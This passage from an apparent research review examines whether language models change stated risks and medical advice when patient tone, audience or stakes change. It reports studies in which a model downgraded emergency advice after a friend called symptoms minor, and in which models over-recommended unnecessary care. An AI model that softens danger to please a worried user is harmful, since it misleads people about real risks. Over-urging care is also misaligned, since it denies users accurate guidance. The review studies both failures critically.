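Fraile Navarro and colleagues warn that the models' advice itself may have changed between formats, not just the scoring, because each format produced a new answer. Their results do show that measured urgency can move by about 30 percentage points when the output format changes. Anyone comparing a calm prompt with a frightened one should therefore use the same output format for both, and preferably repeat the pair in more than one format.

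The rewriting also shows how hard it is to hold the facts fixed. A physician compared the 60 patient-style messages with the originals and found 54 fully faithful to the facts and only one with a major problem, but thought eight messages no longer conveyed the same urgency. One rewritten diabetic case also ends with the patient saying they are worried it might be something serious, so part of the apparent change of format is a change of tone.

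These results don't rule out an effect of the friend's remark, because the test on all 60 vignettes used only prompts without it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the remark on only two emergencies and two models, in the original forced-letter format. Their prompts covered all 16 combinations of race, gender, remark and obstacle, with one answer to each, so the prompts with and without the remark were otherwise matched.

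GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 32 answers. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in 13 of 16 answers without the remark and in only 3 of 16 with it. Most of that drop came from the diabetic case, where it went from 8 of 8 to 1 of 8. The effect is much larger than the one ChatGPT Health showed, is clearly towards less urgent care, and occurs in cases that the original physicians considered unambiguous. But the result comes from two vignettes, and the physician who later reviewed the benchmark did not agree that the asthma case required emergency care. A separate check removed the answer format from two prompts that contained the remark, but it had no matching prompts without the remark. It therefore can't show whether the remark would also make Claude Opus 4.6 recommend emergency care less often when it answers in ordinary prose.

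### Patients who sound unsure or expressive

Two related projects rewrote the patient's own words to sound more hesitant or more expressive, then compared models with people who have medical training. Unlike a friend's opinion, these rewrites don't even appear to add information.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to rewrite 100 patient questions, half from a set of cancer cases and half from a Reddit forum where doctors answer. Hesitant versions gained phrases such as "kind of" and "maybe", while expressive versions gained exclamations such as "wow" and intensifiers such as "really". Four models and 36 medical students then answered yes or no to whether each patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. These questions are about advice, which is close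 to stated risk but not the same.

The models were much more cautious than the students from the start. They hardly ever recommended managing at home and nearly always recommended a test or other resource. The average rates of each recommendation didn't reveal how individual answers changed after the rewrites, so the researchers measured stability with mutual information. This is the amount that someone's answer to the original case tells you about their answer to the rewritten one:

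$$I = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the answers before and after the rewrite, $P(a,b)$ is how often that pair occurs, and $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are how often each answer occurs overall. The students scored higher than the models on nearly every comparison, and Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that tone affects models more than people.

This conclusion needs some care because mutual information can't be high for someone who nearly always gives the same answer. Consider a model that recommends home care for 2 patients in 100 and never changes an answer after a rewrite. Its mutual information is about 0.14 bits. A student who recommends home care for 40 patients in 100 and changes 20 answers, 10 in each direction, scores about 0.26 bits and so looks more stable than the model. Since the real models' answers were so lopsided, some of their low scores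 probably come from this limit.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. No student saw two versions of the same case, so ordinary disagreement between students counted as instability, and the students agreed only moderately with each other. It's hard to say which bias is larger. The share of answers that changed would have been a clearer measure.

The second project is larger and reports changes in accuracy. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,356 annotations from ten physicians and more than 225,000 answers from five models. They asked the same three questions and counted the majority view of three physicians on the original version of each case as the correct answer. The rewrites were milder than the first project's. GPT-4o added at most one or two intensifiers or hedges per sentence to messages from the forum and the cancer set. Other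 rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender.

On the original cases, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians, at 91.7% against 90.5%. Expressive wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. Physicians' accuracy also fell by about five points, averaging 83.6% on expressive messages compared with 88–90% on the original messages from the same two sources. Part of that fall comes from the scoring, because the physicians who read the original cases also set the correct answers. Gender rewrites are subject to the same scoring effect and lowered physicians' accuracy by about two points, so perhaps three of the five points reflect a real response to expressive wording.

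That response may be reasonable. The instructions to GPT-4o included emphasising the symptoms slightly, and a patient whose arms "really" hurt may be in more pain. To deal with this, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases in which the physicians' majority view was the same for the original and the rewrite. These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, over the gender and tone rewrites together:

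| Who answered | Should the patient come in? | Are tests or a referral needed? | All three questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.5 | −3.4 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −6.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −16.3 | −15.6 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −12.5 | −19.5 | −14.2 |

Changing only the tone also had some large effects. When patients sounded unsure, GPT-4o's accuracy in judging whether they should come in fell from 96.0% to 86.6%. When patients sounded expressive, Qwen's accuracy in judging whether they could manage at home fell from 78.5% to 67.1%.

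The table makes the physicians look steadier than it should, because the researchers kept a case only if the majority of physicians gave the same answer after the rewrite. A fairer comparison would use one panel to choose the cases and a second to compare with the models. The filter is still a useful check on whether a rewrite changed the facts. If several physicians give the same advice afterward, the case probably didn't change much, although they may give the same yes or no while being more or less worried.

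A second problem is the lack of a neutral paraphrase like the one Yang and colleagues used, and DeepSeek's results show why it matters. Its average accuracy fell by 15.0 points with gender rewrites and 15.4 with tone rewrites (the tone comparison is rough because only some cases had tone versions). Rewriting in general seems to lower that model's accuracy, so it would be a mistake to call the second figure a response to emotion. Qwen lost 10.4 points with gender rewrites and 18.5 with tone rewrites, which is better evidence that tone itself matters. MedGemma's accuracy barely changed, but it was also the least accurate model on the original cases.

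The models recommended unnecessary care, such as a visit or a test, more often than physicians did, and rewrites that changed how the patient sounded tended to increase this. However, Qwen missed more patients who needed care under some rewrites, and DeepSeek made both kinds of error. A tendency to soothe anxious users doesn't explain this pattern on its own. It also doesn't contradict Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour, since a patient who says "really" doesn't suggest an answer the way a friend who calls the symptoms minor does.

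### Emotional headlines and equivalent numbers

Outside medicine, researchers reported in November 2026 that emotional headlines raised models' severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points on a five-point scale. Supplying the article as well shrank the effect by 54% to 80%, leaving at most about 0.4 points.

That reduction suggests that the models were partly using the headline to fill in missing facts. Someone who has only a headline can reasonably guess that an alarming one describes a worse event, but having the article leaves less to guess. The remaining effect is more suspicious, but the emotional headlines also expressed the quantity differently, so emotion may not explain all of it. A cleaner experiment would keep the number in the same form and change only the adjectives.

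Number formats should be tested separately. An operation that 90 of 100 patients survive and an operation that kills 10 of 100 carry the same risk of death, so a model should give the same probability for both. Unlike a friend's remark, the second description adds only emphasis, so a change in the answer is much harder to defend. It still helps to ask for the probability and the severity separately, because a model might correctly repeat "10%" in both cases but call the operation "fairly safe" in one and "dangerous" in the other. The stated risk would then have changed only in the model's wording.

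Wording also tends to change with the person asking. Patients and specialists describe an injury differently, so the gap Gökmen and colleagues found between ChatGPT's answers for the two groups may come from vocabulary as well as from who is asking.

### Why a tone effect doesn't identify its cause

The three medical teams offer different but plausible explanations for the faults they found. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health tends towards middling urgency ratings because extreme cases are rare in training data, and that friends' remarks matter most where the model is already uncertain. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think that ChatGPT Health's failures more plausibly come from the way OpenAI configured the product, combined with the format of the test. Gourabathina and colleagues mention that developers optimise models for broad helpfulness, harmlessness and people's preferences,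 without explicit attention to clinical trade-offs. Only this last explanation involves rater pressure. None of the teams could check their explanations, because they all tested finished models.

The formula for preference tuning shows what is missing. Write $\ell(w)$ for the log-odds that a model answers "low risk" rather than "high risk" when the patient uses wording $w$, and $\Delta r(w)$ for the extra reward that "low risk" earns with that wording. Taking logarithms of the odds formula gives

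$$\ell_{\text{tuned}}(w) = \ell_{\text{ref}}(w) + \frac{\Delta r(w)}{\beta}$$

Subtracting the calm version from the frightened one then gives the effect that a paired prompt measures:

$$\ell_{\text{tuned}}(\text{fright}) - \ell_{\text{tuned}}(\text{calm}) = \left[\ell_{\text{ref}}(\text{fright}) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(\text{calm})\right] + \frac{\Delta r(\text{fright}) - \Delta r(\text{calm})}{\beta}$$

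The first term is the difference that existed before preference tuning. For example, the model might have learned from forums, or from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, that people often answer frightened posters with reassurance. The second term is what preference tuning added. A test on the finished model measures only their sum.

A model might answer "low risk" 40% of the time to calm patients and 60% of the time to frightened ones, a difference of 0.81 in log-odds. If the reference model already differed by 0.81, preference tuning added nothing to the difference. If the reference model treated both patients alike and $\beta$ is 0.1, then "low risk" received only 0.08 more reward with frightened patients than with calm ones. That extra reward can reflect credit for accuracy as well as rater pressure. The finished model gives the same answers in both cases. Experiments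 that train a model to be warmer and then repeat the same prompts can distinguish the two cases, because they change the training but not the wording.

The subtraction also removes any pressure that is the same in both versions. Suppose the reference model says "low risk" 30% of the time whatever the patient's tone, and raters give reassurance 0.1 more reward regardless of who is asking. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the tuned model says "low risk" about 54% of the time to calm and frightened patients alike. It passes the tone test, even though both patients are now much more likely to be told that a serious symptom is low risk.

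## Does stated risk change when only the audience or the stakes change?

If a prompt changes only the audience or the stakes and describes the hazard in the same words, the stated probability should stay the same, although higher stakes can justify different advice. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tried adding sentences about the audience and the stakes, among others, and three of the four frontier models tested this way hardly reacted. But the study measured which gambles the models chose, not what probabilities they stated, and the prompt itself gave the odds, so the result is related to stated risk but doesn't test it.

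### Gambles and sure amounts

The models chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (otherwise nothing) and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but someone who dislikes risk will accept less than 10 for certain. The sure amount they find as good as the gamble is their *certainty equivalent*. For example, a model that gambles when the alternative is a sure 7, but takes a sure 8, has a certainty equivalent of about 7.5. It would give up as much as about 2.5 tokens on average to avoid the risk.

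The researchers offered each of the eleven whole-number amounts 50 times and fitted a curve to how often the model took the sure amount $x$:

$$P(\text{sure} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 x)}}$$

The certainty equivalent is the $x$ at which this probability is 50%, which equals $-b_0/b_1$. Models that pick the option with the higher average payoff score about 9.5 rather than 10, because they gamble when the sure amount is 9 and usually take the sure amount when it is 10 and the two options tie.

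### Thirty added sentences

The researchers then inserted one extra piece of text at a time between the instructions and the two options. They count 31 versions, but one is the unchanged prompt, which leaves 30 additions:

| Subject of the addition | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who will see the answer | 3 | A financial adviser, a poker group, a spreadsheet |
| What the tokens are worth | 9 | This is a throwaway round; a charity will receive money in proportion to the tokens |
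| What other people choose | 3 | Most people take the certain amount |
| The purpose of the exercise | 6 | A gambling simulation, an AI safety evaluation |
| The model's past choices | 3 | The uncertain option worked out well last time |
| Something irrelevant | 6 | It is a Tuesday; the Atlantic Ocean is getting wider |

The adviser suggests caution and the poker group suggests daring, while the spreadsheet is neutral. The irrelevant additions, including a paragraph about rocks, serve as the baseline.

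Each figure below is the gap, in tokens, between a model's highest and lowest certainty equivalents:

| Model | Added sentences | Rewording only | Order of the two options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.907 | 0.860 | 0.950 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A larger gap means a less stable model. In their commentary on these results, Mikaelson and colleagues call Opus 5 "substantially more stable" than the others, which must be a slip, because it was the least stable of the four. Elsewhere in the paper, they correctly describe the other three as almost perfectly stable.

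The 0.9 tokens does not establish that Opus 5 responded to audience or stakes, because rewording the prompt without adding information moved Opus 5 almost as far, as did swapping the order of the options. The appendices list the text of every addition but give no separate results for the audience sentences or the stakes sentences. From the table alone, the widest gap could be between a sentence about other people's choices and one about a gambling simulation.

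The zeros are also less conclusive than they look. For the rewordings and the added sentences, the researchers measured the gap over only the 80% of versions that varied least, which leaves out about six of the 31. Only three of the added sentences concern the audience, so a model could react strongly to the adviser and the poker group and still score zero. The zeros do show that most of the additions had no effect on these three models. Publishing the 31 certainty equivalents would show whether the others did.

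The stakes sentences also don't show whether a model would lower its threshold for a precaution when only the possible loss grows. In the flooded-basement example, only the loss grew, so the advice flipped. Telling a model that its tokens matter a great deal makes both the gamble and the sure amount more valuable, so a model that picks the option with the higher average payoff should make the same choice as before.

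Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are stable because they calculate the average payoff and act on it, which gives the same answer however the question is asked. That calculation needs numbers, and changes to the prompt mattered more when the model had to judge for itself how bad the low outcome was. They moved its switching point by 15% to 24% of the scale in three such scenarios, but by only 1% to 6% in three where the prompt stated a fixed consequence, such as a bridge closing. Most reports of real hazards leave a lot to judgement, so I expect less stability there than in the token game.

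### Larger sums and other people's tokens

Larger sums did change the choices of several frontier models. In a separate experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues kept the odds at 50% and raised the gamble's average value from $10 to $10 million. To avoid gambling, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept about 5% less than the average at $10 and about 15% less at $10 million. This discount rose from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from roughly zero to 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two smaller or older open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, always stayed within 4% of the average.

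Being more cautious at higher stakes isn't necessarily a fault. The largest gamble paid either $5 million or $15 million, and a discount of 15% means valuing it the same as a certain $8.5 million, rather than its average payout of $10 million. Plenty of sensible people would do the same, since the first few million dollars change a life more than the next few. The researchers suggest that the models may imitate human caution in their training data, or that alignment training may have made them more careful when more is at stake. Rater pressure could be part of the second explanation, but tests on finished models can't distinguish between the two explanations.

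The recipient of the tokens also affected the choices of five of the nine models tested, and all five were more cautious for a person than for themselves. The researchers asked each model to choose for itself, for a person or for another AI system, and to estimate the preferences of whoever it represented. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a person. Opus 5's figures were 9.10 and 7.98, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 9.50 for every recipient. Many people dislike risk, so this caution may just be a good estimate of what the person would want. The person who bears a risk is not always the person who reads about it, so this experiment is weak evidence about the effect of audience.

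Finally, the researchers told the models that their tokens would instead determine extra computing power, how strongly someone would steer a model towards helpful behaviour, or dollars for a person. Of the 20 shifts that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, 18 were towards the sure amount. For instance, Gemini's certainty equivalent for a person fell by another 0.67 tokens when each token was worth $10. The researchers did not test an equally long but irrelevant explanation for comparison, so some of the smaller shifts may be reactions to a longer prompt.

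A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused so many of these questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when it described the sure option first. Paired tests should count refusals as results, because dropping them could hide the largest effect of an edit.

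### Penalties for a wrong answer

Exam questions offer a cleaner test of stakes. A researcher can keep the question the same and change only what a mistake costs. Suppose a correct answer earns $a$ points, a wrong one loses $b$, and a refusal scores zero. A model whose chance of being right is $c$ should answer when $ca > (1-c)b$, which means

$$c > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

This threshold works like the one for precautions. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 8, the model should answer only if it is at least 89% sure. If a right answer gains 8 points and a wrong answer loses 1, the threshold falls to 11%, so the model should answer even if it is guessing blindly among four options, with a 25% chance of being right.

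Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found that models from 2024 and early 2025 didn't adapt in this way. In the most extreme case, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of a set of very hard science questions. They also refused some questions when guessing could only help them.

The models could do the arithmetic. When the researchers replaced the science questions with a pure gamble that had the same payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time in the hopeless case. They seem to have had trouble combining the payoffs with their own uncertainty. Asking for the answer, the confidence and the decision in three separate prompts helped a lot when the penalty for errors was large. With 1 point to gain and 8 to lose, GPT-4o's average score on the science questions rose from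 −3.21 to −0.05, still slightly below the zero it would have scored by refusing every question.

These scores measure whether the decision changed, but not whether the penalty also affected the stated probability. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, measured both. They varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, against 1 point for a correct one, and asked the models for their confidence. The stated confidence hardly changed, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. But the models' willingness to answer hardly changed either, even though they should decline uncertain questions more often when the penalty is higher.

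On a very difficult exam, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67% when the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 points or more. The rule for these penalties is to answer only when confidence is above a threshold, which is 91% at 10 points and rises with the penalty. GPT-5-mini's decisions matched this rule only about a quarter of the time. Applying the rule to each model's own stated confidence improved results for all ten models in that comparison, but telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

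This is the best evidence here that a model's stated probability can stay the same when the stakes change. But that probability is the chance that the model's own answer is correct, and someone asking about a flood or a stroke wants to know the chance of harm. The failure to adapt may also be specific to the task or to older models, since GPT-5.6 Terra followed changing thresholds fairly well in Smolin and Wilder's kidney disease experiment.

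*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) is a pilot study in which models bet fictional coins. The chance to win coins raised accuracy only slightly, and the gain was not statistically significant. But models were right about 99% of the time when they bet at least 40,000 coins, and much less often when they made tiny bets. Bet size could therefore serve as a second measure of confidence when a model's stated probability looks suspiciously steady.

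### Who the patient is and who is asking

Changing who a question is about can alter one part of a model's answer far more often than another. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, gave three models 705 dental X-rays and varied only the stated race and sex of the patient. In comparisons with a prompt that listed both as "Not stated", GPT-5.4 changed its confidence in its diagnosis 45.6% of the time and its urgency rating 0.2% of the time.

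The 45.6% figure for confidence mostly reflects how sensitive the measure is. Confidence ran from 0 to 100, so a move from 80 to 81 counted as a change, while urgency had only five levels. Every prompt also described the same three weeks of intermittent discomfort, so there was little reason for urgency ratings to vary. The differences between groups were tiny. The largest for GPT-5.4 was about half a point of confidence, between Hispanic and white patients.

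A second control prompt gives more reason to doubt that the 45.6% reflects a response to race or sex. The first control left those two fields empty, and the second removed them. GPT-5.4's confidence differed between the two controls on 369 of the 705 images (52%), so deleting the empty fields changed its confidence at least as often as filling them in. The researchers never repeated an identical prompt, so we don't know how often its confidence would have changed anyway. Race and sex also describe the patient, so even a real effect would not show that the model adjusts its answer to the reader.

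Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, did vary the person asking. They put 50 harmless safety questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, to five open models. The person asking was anonymous or claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher. These are the shares of answers that contained a safety caveat:

| Who asks | Answers with a caveat |
| --- | --- |
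| Anonymous | 90.8% |
| Patient | 99.2% |
| Physician | 94.4% |
| Researcher | 89.6% |

Sadi and colleagues predicted that experts would get fewer caveats, and the results don't support that. Patients got the most caveats, but their prompts said "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this", even when the question was about ladders. Someone who has just started a new medicine may have good reason to be careful on a ladder, so the sentence changes the facts as well as the audience. The researchers therefore decline to call the result a patient effect.

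On a separate set of 50 medical questions, answers averaged 188 words for anonymous users and 259 to 268 words for users who stated an identity. Patients and physicians got answers of about the same length, so length depended more on whether users stated an identity than on which one they stated. Neither caveats nor length measures stated risk directly.

Only one of these tests varied the reader of a probability estimate about the world, and it was small and informal. GPT-4o estimated how likely researchers were to solve AI alignment (roughly, making AI systems reliably do what people intend) before 2040, in eight fresh conversations for each of four audiences. Its estimates differed little between a researcher and a policy-maker as the reader. Adding that the aim was to reassure the reader raised the estimate by nearly 30% in both cases.

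Here a higher probability is the comforting answer, so the shift is what one would expect from a model trying to please. But the prompt told the model to reassure someone, and the model may have been following that instruction. It would have been better to give the same probability and explain it more gently. The test used 32 answers about one unanswerable question and did not check whether adding an irrelevant sentence would also change the answer. Its main use is to suggest a hypothesis for further study, that the purpose of an answer may affect a stated risk more than the reader's job does.

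### One hazard report for three readers

None of these experiments changes only the reader and separately measures the model's stated probability of harm, its advice and its manner. Such a test would be fairly easy to build.

Suppose inspectors find that the wall of a solvent tank near some houses has thinned. Of 1,000 similar tanks with the same damage, 30 leaked within a year, so the evidence supports a risk of about 3%. Emptying the tank during repairs would cost £10,000, and a leak would cost about £1 million. The expected loss from a leak is £30,000, which is more than the cost of emptying the tank, so the company should empty it.

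In every prompt, the report has gone to a government regulator, the company's chief executive and a resident of the nearest street, and the model is asked to write a letter to one of them. Naming all three each time gives the model the same evidence whichever letter it writes. If the prompt named only the recipient, a resident might be evidence that somebody had smelt solvent, and a regulator might be evidence of earlier violations.

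The scoring would look like this:

| Part of the answer | How to score it | What should happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | Ask for the chance of a leak within a year once the letter is finished; also have people estimate it from the letter alone | Same for all three readers |
| Advice | Record what the letter recommends for the tank, and separately what it tells the reader to do | Same for the tank; the reader's own steps may differ |
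| Manner | Count technical terms, hedges and warnings; rate warmth | May differ if the implied probability doesn't |

Researchers should measure the probability in two ways, by asking the model for a number and by having people estimate one from the letter it writes, because a model could answer "3%" when asked and still tell a resident that there is no cause for concern. The people estimating from the letter shouldn't know who it was for, so researchers should remove greetings and job titles first.

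Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, provide a useful template, although they changed the wording of a probability rather than the audience. They described the same odds as a chance of either success or not succeeding, and scored the recommendation, the risk and the confidence separately. Three people who didn't know which wording the model had seen also rated 140 pairs of answers. The negative wording raised their average rating of how risky the answer made the action sound from 3.24 to 3.51 out of 5, but had no clear effect on how certain the answer sounded. A single score for caution would have hidden that difference. The raters agreed only moderately (0.57 for risk and 0.42 for certainty, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a test with three audiences would need more raters or tighter definitions.

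If the resident is worried, two things change at once: the reader's role and the reader's mood. The test should therefore include a calm resident and a worried regulator. Imagine that a model states these risks:

| Reader | Calm | Worried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Resident | 2.9% | 1.5% |

The calm resident gets nearly the same figure as the calm regulator, and worry has a much larger effect when it comes from a resident. Someone who compared only the calm regulator with the worried resident would see the stated risk halve and might wrongly conclude that the model plays down danger to the public. The prompt should make clear that the reader is worried about the report itself, so that the model doesn't take the worry as evidence of a smell or a leak. The same comparison for the executive would show whether the model softens bad news for someone with money at stake.

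Several more versions would make the results easier to interpret:

- an exact repeat of each prompt, to measure the model's own randomness
- an irrelevant detail about the reader, such as a preference for printed letters
- a second inspection that finds a crack, which should raise the probability for everyone
- a leak that would cost £100,000, which should leave the probability at 3% but reverse the advice about emptying the tank
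- a report with no leak statistics, only a description of the damage

The last version is probably the most important. A model given "30 of 1,000" can copy the figure into every letter, much as the frontier models could calculate the value of a token gamble. Without the figure, the model has to estimate the danger itself. People may reasonably disagree about the right answer, but they should agree that it is the same whether the letter is addressed to the regulator, the executive or the resident.

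## How can one tell whether a stated risk is accurate?

Suppose a model puts the chance of a leak from the thinned tank at 15% in its letters to the regulator, the executive and the resident. The model passes every comparison between readers, but its estimate is too high, because only 30 of 1,000 similar tanks (3%) leaked. Paired prompts can't detect this error, because subtracting one answer from another cancels any error that both share.

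Paired prompts also can't show which of two different answers is right. Suppose a model tells calm patients that their risk is 30% and frightened patients with the same symptoms that it is 20%. If 20% of such patients turn out to be seriously ill, the model gave the frightened patients the right figure and exaggerated the risk to the calm ones, even though the difference looks like false reassurance. Detecting either mistake requires a reference outside the model to compare its answers with, and a way to score the comparison.

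### Scoring a set of probabilities

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability in case $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score for stating $p$ is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The first term is smallest when $p = q$, so exaggerating or understating a risk never improves the expected score.

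Calibration error checks whether the probabilities mean what they should. It sorts the cases into bins with similar stated probabilities and compares each bin's average probability $\bar{p}_b$ with the share of its cases in which the harm happened, $\bar{y}_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$.

Suppose 50 patients have worrying symptoms and 18 of them are seriously ill, while another 50 have mild symptoms and 2 are seriously ill. Three models might score as follows:

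| Model | Stated risk, worrying symptoms | Stated risk, mild symptoms | Brier score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same figure for everyone | 20% | 20% | 0.160 | 0 |
| Alarmist | 50% | 10% | 0.146 | 0.10 |
| Accurate | 36% | 4% | 0.134 | 0 |

The model that states a 20% risk for everyone is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide who needs a doctor. The alarmist model overstates the risk in both groups but gets a better Brier score because it distinguishes between them, so either score alone would mislead. Calibration error also doesn't show whether a model overstates or understates risk, which matters a great deal for rater pressure. The simplest remedy is to also report the signed gap between the average stated risk and the share of patients who were ill. The alarmist model's average stated risk is 30%, which is 10 points above the actual 20%.

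Brier scores can mislead when a harm is rare. If a harm happens in 2% of cases, a model that always says 2% scores 0.0196, one that always says 0% scores 0.0200, and one that always says 10% scores 0.0260, so dismissing the danger completely barely worsens the score. A low score therefore means little until one compares it with the score of a forecast that uses only the overall rate and ignores the details of each case. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes this comparison for questions from prediction markets. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) uses a stronger reference. Over 4,974 questions, the best language model working alone scored 0.0946, far better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%, but an outside forecast calibrated on earlier data scored 0.0757.

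Recent models can also be about equally accurate but differ in calibration. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, scored models on 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026, with search limited to material published before that date. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had Brier scores of about 0.18 and 0.17, but calibration errors of 0.110 and 0.058. Most questions were about subjects like company earnings and product launches, so the results are weak evidence of how either model would describe a danger to a worried person.

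### What to compare the answer with

Four standards are available, here from strongest to weakest:

| Standard | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed outcomes | Which of 500 patients had a stroke within a week | Needs many cases, and treatment can prevent the outcome |
| Known frequencies | 30 of 1,000 similar tanks leaked | The case may differ from the group |
| Panels of experts | Two physicians agree on a level of urgency | Experts disagree, and can share a bias |
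| Agreement among models | Most models say 10% | Models share training text and methods |

The first way to check a stated risk is to compare it with outcomes, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose a model says 6% and the true risk is 3%. The expected number of harms in 100 cases is then three instead of six, but even if 6% were right, three or fewer would occur about one time in seven. Outcomes can also mislead when people act on the forecast. If someone goes to hospital because of a model's warning and the doctors prevent a stroke, the warning looks like a false alarm even though it was correct.

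One can check a stated risk against a known frequency without waiting for new outcomes, because the frequency comes from outcomes that somebody has already counted. The difficulty is choosing which past cases to compare, since a tank with a cracked wall doesn't belong with tanks whose walls are only thin. Experts can consider such details, but their judgement may be wrong in the same direction as the model's, particularly if the model learned from what they wrote.

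For many serious risks, the top two standards aren't available. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, suggest first testing a model on similar quantities that people can check, and testing whether its estimates respond to evidence. They treat agreement with experts only as supporting evidence. In their test, models had to predict how often various AI agents succeeded at three published sets of hacking tasks, without seeing the result they were predicting. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the task sets, the correlation with the true success rates fell from above 0.9 to below zero on two of the three sets, so the good predictions depended on relevant knowledge.

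This is encouraging, but predicting a success rate on a test is easier than predicting how many criminals will attempt an attack. The models' ranges of plausible rates also contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the task set.

### Errors towards urgency

Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, tested ten ChatGPT models on 45 real descriptions of symptoms. Two physicians had agreed on the right level of care for each: emergency care, a non-emergency appointment or self-care. Each model judged every case ten times with each of three prompts. Across all the prompts, 88% of the errors overstated the urgency. With the default prompt, which asked just for a level of care, the models recognised only 13.4% of the self-care cases.

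The mix of cases partly explains why 88% of the errors overstated urgency. A model can only overstate urgency in a self-care case and only understate it in an emergency, and the set contained 13 self-care cases but just two emergencies. A model that chose levels at random would overstate urgency in about 62% of its errors. The right baseline is therefore about 62%, not 50%, and the errors still lean clearly towards urgency.

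It doesn't follow that raters caused the lean, or even that the models misjudged the danger. Imagine a patient with a 4% chance of an illness that needs a doctor. If missing the illness is 50 times as bad as a wasted appointment, the patient should see a doctor whenever the probability is above 2%. These three models would all recommend an appointment:

- one that correctly estimates 4% and uses the 2% threshold
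- one that wrongly estimates 20% and uses a 10% threshold
- one that estimates 4% but has learned that raters mark down any answer that doesn't mention a doctor

Physicians who used a 5% threshold would have chosen self-care and counted all three models as wrong. Only the second model is mistaken about the risk. Rater pressure certainly affected only the third model's answer, though it could also have produced the second model's 20%. Kopka and Feufel asked for a level of care, not a probability, so their results can't distinguish these cases.

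The other two prompts do show that some of the caution was easy to change. One told the models to compare the case with typical ones and mentally try out the decision. It raised GPT-4.1's recognition of self-care cases from 0% to 43.8%, but lowered its accuracy on non-emergency cases from 90% to 83.3%. GPT-4.1 got roughly six more self-care cases right and two more non-emergency cases wrong. It could evidently recognise many milder cases, but the prompt may have made it more willing to recommend self-care as well as better at judging when to recommend it.

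GPT-5.2 rarely recommended self-care when it was appropriate, whatever the prompt, although GPT-5.1 sometimes did. Kopka and Feufel think the newer version may have shifted towards recommending professional care, and they cite earlier work that attributes such caution to built-in safety measures. Those measures could include preference tuning, but also written instructions unrelated to raters' preferences. ChatGPT Health made the opposite error in the *Nature Medicine* study, where it underestimated the urgency of about half the emergencies. Kopka and Feufel's cases include only two emergencies, too few to test for that failure.

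### Why models fall on both sides of the experts

Whether an estimate of cyber risk looks too high or too low can depend heavily on what it is compared with. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) calculated risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker each year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They asked nine experts how access to AI would change these factors for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same questions, and it answered as five imaginary experts.

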